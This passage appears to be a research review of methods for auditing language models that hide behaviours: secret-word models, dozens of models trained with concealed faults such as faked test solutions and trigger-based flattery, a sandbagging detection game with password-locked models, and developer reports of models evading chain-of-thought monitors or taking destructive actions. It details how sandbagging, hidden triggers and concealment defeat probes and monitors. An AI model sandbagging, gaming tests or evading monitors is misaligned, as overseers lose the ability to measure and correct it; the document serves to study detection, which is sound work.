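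The results for the secret word differed when the model was given ordinary requests for a hint. The auditor guessed the word 42% of the time from the hints alone, and about 85% of the time when it also had tokens from the logit lens or the SAE. The model has to represent the word to write a hint about it, but it can refuse a direct question without using the word. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind of model, found an SAE feature for the secret word "smile" that was strongly active on several tokens of an answer that never contained the word. An auditor should therefore read activations while the model is doing something that depends on the secret, which is hard to arrange without some idea of what the secret is.

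Activation methods sometimes lowered the auditor's score in Cywiński and colleagues' results, although they say the methods consistently helped. On ordinary prompts with an encoded instruction, the logit lens lowered the score from 24 to 19 and SAE descriptions lowered it to 20. In a control experiment, the auditor's success rate dropped from 42% to 9% when it received the same exchanges together with SAE tokens from the original model, which had no secret word. Irrelevant features are therefore worse than no features, at least for a small auditor, and most features in a real audit would be irrelevant.

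The near-perfect prompting scores should also be discounted somewhat. Anyone who noticed a Base64 string could read it with a free decoder, but the team deliberately chose an auditor that couldn't. The prefilled words imply that a secret exists, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tries a version that relies less on such knowledge, in which the auditor rephrases a question as the start of a statement without adding information. Auditors also need access that allows prefilling. When *Spilling the Beans* appeared, Anthropic's API supported it but OpenAI's did not.

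The activation methods' results depended heavily on the training data. In an earlier draft of the study, the word and gender models were trained without any unrelated conversations, and the activation methods did unrealistically well on the secret word. The published version uses ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material. Minder and colleagues found the same weakness in activation differences.

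### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, in which the auditor must work out what kind of behaviour to look for. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one model flatters its users, one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results.

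The 56 models combine fourteen hidden behaviours with two ways of training each behaviour and two ways of training the model to conceal it. Some models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing how evaluators had observed it in a model called PRISM-4. Each model then received one of two kinds of concealment training. The milder kind trained the model on answers from which another model had removed any confession, and the harsher kind also penalised the original confessions.

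The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
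|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the answers. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with no chat format. Petri is an automated auditing tool that turns short scenarios into long test conversations.

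Much of the winning tool's lead comes from how the models learned their behaviour. Its success rate on the models trained on documents was 87% with the milder concealment and 83% with the harsher one. The four groups are the same size, so its overall average of 58% implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. A model trained on 40,000 reports about its own behaviour will tend to write similar reports when it continues raw text, but a real attacker wouldn't train a backdoored model on such reports. On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the harsher concealment, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two points.

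SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from prefilled confessions did best among the tools that use activations, and each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. On models with the harsher concealment, the five tools that use activations averaged between three and four points worse than no extra tool.

The SAE did help with one model, which argues against AI regulation whenever somebody mentions specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. It was found in eight runs using a list of SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government, in 14 using activation oracles, and in 15 using prefilling or text completion with a helper. However, this model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools, including the filter that discards incoherent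 SAE features, so the SAE result may be optimistic.

The experiment also used the SAE in a fairly weak way. The tool recorded the 50 strongest features at each token on 50 fixed prompts, and other models filtered out those that looked like noise. It didn't subtract the original Llama's features, which OpenAI's ranking by mean shift would have done. An auditor with access to the original Llama could have started from a shorter and more relevant list.

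In the behaviour most like a backdoor, the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the activation tools helped to find it, which is unsurprising because the 50 prompts were unlikely to contain the trigger. User persona sampling with a helper exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and in 14 on the model trained on demonstrations, both with the milder concealment. The models invented users who mentioned their jobs at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how the models treated people from other companies.

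Microsoft's trigger scanner exploits the same kind of leak. The demonstration-trained model is the more interesting of the two because the team planted its behaviour by training it to predict only the assistant's messages. At that stage, the trigger had appeared many times in the model's input, but the model had not been trained to produce it. A model may therefore leak a trigger even if the attacker avoids training it to produce one, although the later concealment training could have contributed to this leak.

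These success rates don't account for false accusations. Every model had a planted behaviour, and an investigator with ten guesses could succeed even if nine were wrong. Someone who always listed flattery, excessive agreement and a few other common faults would sometimes be right without examining the model. In a real audit, following up ten suspicions about a model with nothing wrong would waste a lot of work.

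As a quality check, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of investigations for behaviours other than the planted ones. In a fifth of the transcripts, the scan found that the model under investigation had continued past the end of its answer and written the user's reply as well. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the harsher concealment training. The cause was a mistake in the data, where 11.2% of the training pairs contained a user's message in place of an answer. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments.

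### Clues that the investigator didn't use

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool on its own by checking whether its output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. A tool could do well on this test and still fail to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several causes.

In two thirds of its runs with text completion and no helper, the agent never called the tool. Without a helper, it succeeded about 15% of the time on behaviours that the same tool reliably exposed with one. It also wasted prefills on words that the audited model would probably have produced anyway.

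Other tools gave the agent false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. With Petri's summaries, the agent asked the model about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of these runs it used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

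In the remaining cases, the agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the SAE returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a very good clue, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model wrote expected results into its programs. The agent made a similar mistake with plain text. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

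A stronger investigator might have understood the programming clue, so the SAE's poor result may be partly due to Haiku 4.5. But text completion with a helper gave the same agent evidence it could use. The comparison measures how useful each tool is to a particular auditor, and a human expert might rank the tools differently.

### Looking for models that underperform on purpose

Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ran a game with both decoys and human auditors. A red team submitted five models with their scores on up to five tests of skills such as science, programming and hacking. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. It had 160 person-hours to study outputs, try prompts and read activations, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

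To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50%. This rule probably pushed the team's estimates towards the extremes.

| Model | What the red team had done | Estimate before training access | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
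| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Of the five models, the blue team got one right in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have got two or three right. The team's one success in the first phase, Oak, was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak's results on a test of general reasoning, where Oak wasn't sandbagging. Five models are too few for the score to mean much, but the reasons for the mistakes are informative.

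The red team made Cedar by training Llama 3.3 70B to reproduce the full next-token probabilities of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, unless a string of otherwise unused tokens came before the prompt. Cedar therefore made the mistakes that a genuinely weaker model would make, and its outputs did not reveal the hidden behaviour. The blue team considered it the only model fit to deploy.

The blue team made the opposite error with Yew, which was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that do nothing. The team had been comparing all its suspects with Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted reference, yet it rated Yew 95% likely to be sandbagging because it expected a larger model to do better and found Yew's repeated failures suspicious. New prompts didn't help, because they improved the scores of some harmless models more than Cedar's, and even prompts irrelevant to the task sometimes raised a score.

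The same methods had worked fairly well in an earlier practice game, where the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms on the three harmless ones. But in that game the red team had made little effort to deceive the blue team, and the harmless models had no distracting behaviours.

#### Probes that were right about Cedar

Deception probes modelled on Apollo's gave the blue team its best evidence in the first phase. Cedar's scores were higher than the reference model's across many of the tests, at both a middle layer and the last one, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the scores fell when they supplied the password. Oddly, the probe tended to indicate more deception in the tic-tac-toe games that Cedar played correctly.

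The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Double negatives set off false alarms on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had intended. Maple also looked deceptive, but only when the blue team compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set. The probes failed to detect Oak's sandbagging, since their scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. The red team wasn't allowed to train its models against probes, so an attacker without that restriction could probably have made the probes even less reliable.

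After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained new probes specifically to detect sandbagging, using examples in which Llama 3.1 8B underperformed when told to. These probes detected Cedar on some tests but missed it on others, and they didn't detect Oak.

#### One correct example

The blue team changed its verdict on Cedar once it had training access. The most effective method in the game was to fine-tune a model on a single correct solution to one test and measure how much the model's score on that test rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, by roughly as much as sandbagging had lowered them.

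Some harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a science test, which kept the blue team suspicious of it, and the trusted reference gained 10 points on one set of reasoning problems. Part of such a gain comes from the procedure, because the team trained on the one example repeatedly and kept the version with the highest test score, which favours lucky results. Nearly every model could reach a perfect score on tic-tac-toe because the opponent always made the same moves, so the model only had to copy the example.

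The blue team ran out of time before it could train Yew at all, or Oak on a hacking task. Taylor and colleagues later found that training Oak on one example of that task would have raised its score by about 35 points. The password raises the score by only 13, so the training must have done more than remove the sandbagging. Training on other tests didn't raise Oak's hacking score. An auditor would therefore have to train on exactly the right test to catch a model that sandbags as narrowly as Oak.

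The password that makes Oak perform normally is an indentation of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the descriptions of its tools. A person reading the prompts would have no reason to notice this, and a filter for strange words would not flag it.

This method is more useful to a developer measuring what a model can do than to an investigator checking whether it was hiding something. If training raises every model to its full ability, the developer can measure that ability accurately and may not need to know which models were sandbagging. Like Tice and colleagues' noise test, the method needs an answer key, so it can't be used to look for an unknown backdoor.

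#### SAEs and noise after the game

The blue team didn't use SAEs, because training a new one for every model would have taken too long. Taylor and colleagues later tried SAEs on Cedar and Oak, which share a base model that already had a public SAE. By then they knew that both models were sandbagging.

Some of the strongest features on the tests concerned programming errors, hedging and refusals, which an auditor might find suspicious. A feature described as the assistant admitting that its information may be wrong rose more on tests than in ordinary chat, especially in Cedar. This rise was visible only after the researchers corrected for the feature's unusually low activity in Cedar's ordinary conversations. The feature wasn't among Cedar's strongest, so the blue team would have had to know to look for it, and its strength was only weakly related to how much Cedar was sandbagging.

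On the same tests, the original Llama model's strongest feature was described as the assistant explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor who saw this in an unknown model could easily have mistaken it for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers still disagree about whether SAEs would have helped.

They also added noise to the weights, which had multiplied some sandbagging models' scores in work by Tice and colleagues. Here the best noisy score was on average 1.09 times the normal one on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 1.04 times on tasks where it wasn't. Versions with the password often improved as well, so an auditor would have had trouble setting a threshold for detecting sandbagging.

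Prefilling and user personas had exposed secrets in the other studies, but user personas didn't expose Cedar or Oak. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate a weaker one may have no description of itself as underperforming, and so nothing to confess. The AuditBench results fit this explanation, since models trained on text describing their behaviour confessed more often than models trained only on examples of it. The gender model is a partial exception, because it was trained on examples that never stated the user's gender. When an auditor who already knew what to ask prefilled its answer, it revealed the gender 95% of the time.

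The rules barred the blue team from working out which public models the suspect models came from, so it couldn't make the obvious check of comparing their scores. That would have shown that Cedar scored much lower than the original Llama 3.3 70B. A buyer of a fine-tuned open model can often make this comparison, but an inspector testing a company's newest model usually can't.

### What developers report using before release

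Developers know how they trained their models and can read the models' activations. Some describe their internal investigations in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Outsiders without access to the weights can't repeat these analyses.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that it experimented with activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs during its alignment assessment. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another on the way to an output. Anthropic seems to have used SAEs on a larger scale for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, part of an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic chose SAE features for reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and an automated system then monitored transcripts sampled during the later stages of training.

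According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, Anthropic trained the SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a version from the later stages of training. That should reduce the problem that Smith and colleagues at DeepMind had with public SAEs, which lacked features specific to chat. The features have labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and Anthropic used gradients to estimate which ones affect the output. The Gaperon experiments showed that such estimates still need to be checked by intervention.

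*Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a personal wiki, quotes the model's card as stating that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. If this is right, reading only the answers would have missed much of the suspicion, which bears directly on how far behavioural tests can be trusted. But there is no ground truth for private suspicion, so the figure depends on how Anthropic distinguished a model that suspects a test from one that merely processes text resembling a test.

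Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internals indicated an awareness that these actions were transgressive. The actions were already visible in the transcripts, so the internal evidence helped to explain a known behaviour, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, points out that the models Anthropic used to evaluate Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The reviewer also thinks the card underestimates how often the model recognises that it is being tested.

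OpenAI's published work on GPT-6 Astra puts more weight on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI reports that models of the Astra class could evade monitors that read this reasoning, mostly in tests that told them to do so. It concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic similarly writes, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that auditing "is starting to get really hard" and will need new methods, such as ones based on interpretability.

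OpenAI has described two uses of classifiers that read activations, both for monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company added them to GPT-5.6 to detect users who try to misuse the model for cyberattacks. In August 2026, OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its own models during training and internal use, with activation classifiers as the first of several stages. Neither use is an audit, because the operator has to decide beforehand which behaviour the classifier should detect.

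Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents a method that turns an activation directly into text, partly because trained researchers have to interpret SAE output with care. AuditBench's investigator had the same difficulty with its programming clue. Readable text would help such an auditor if it were accurate, but the descriptions from activation oracles often aren't.
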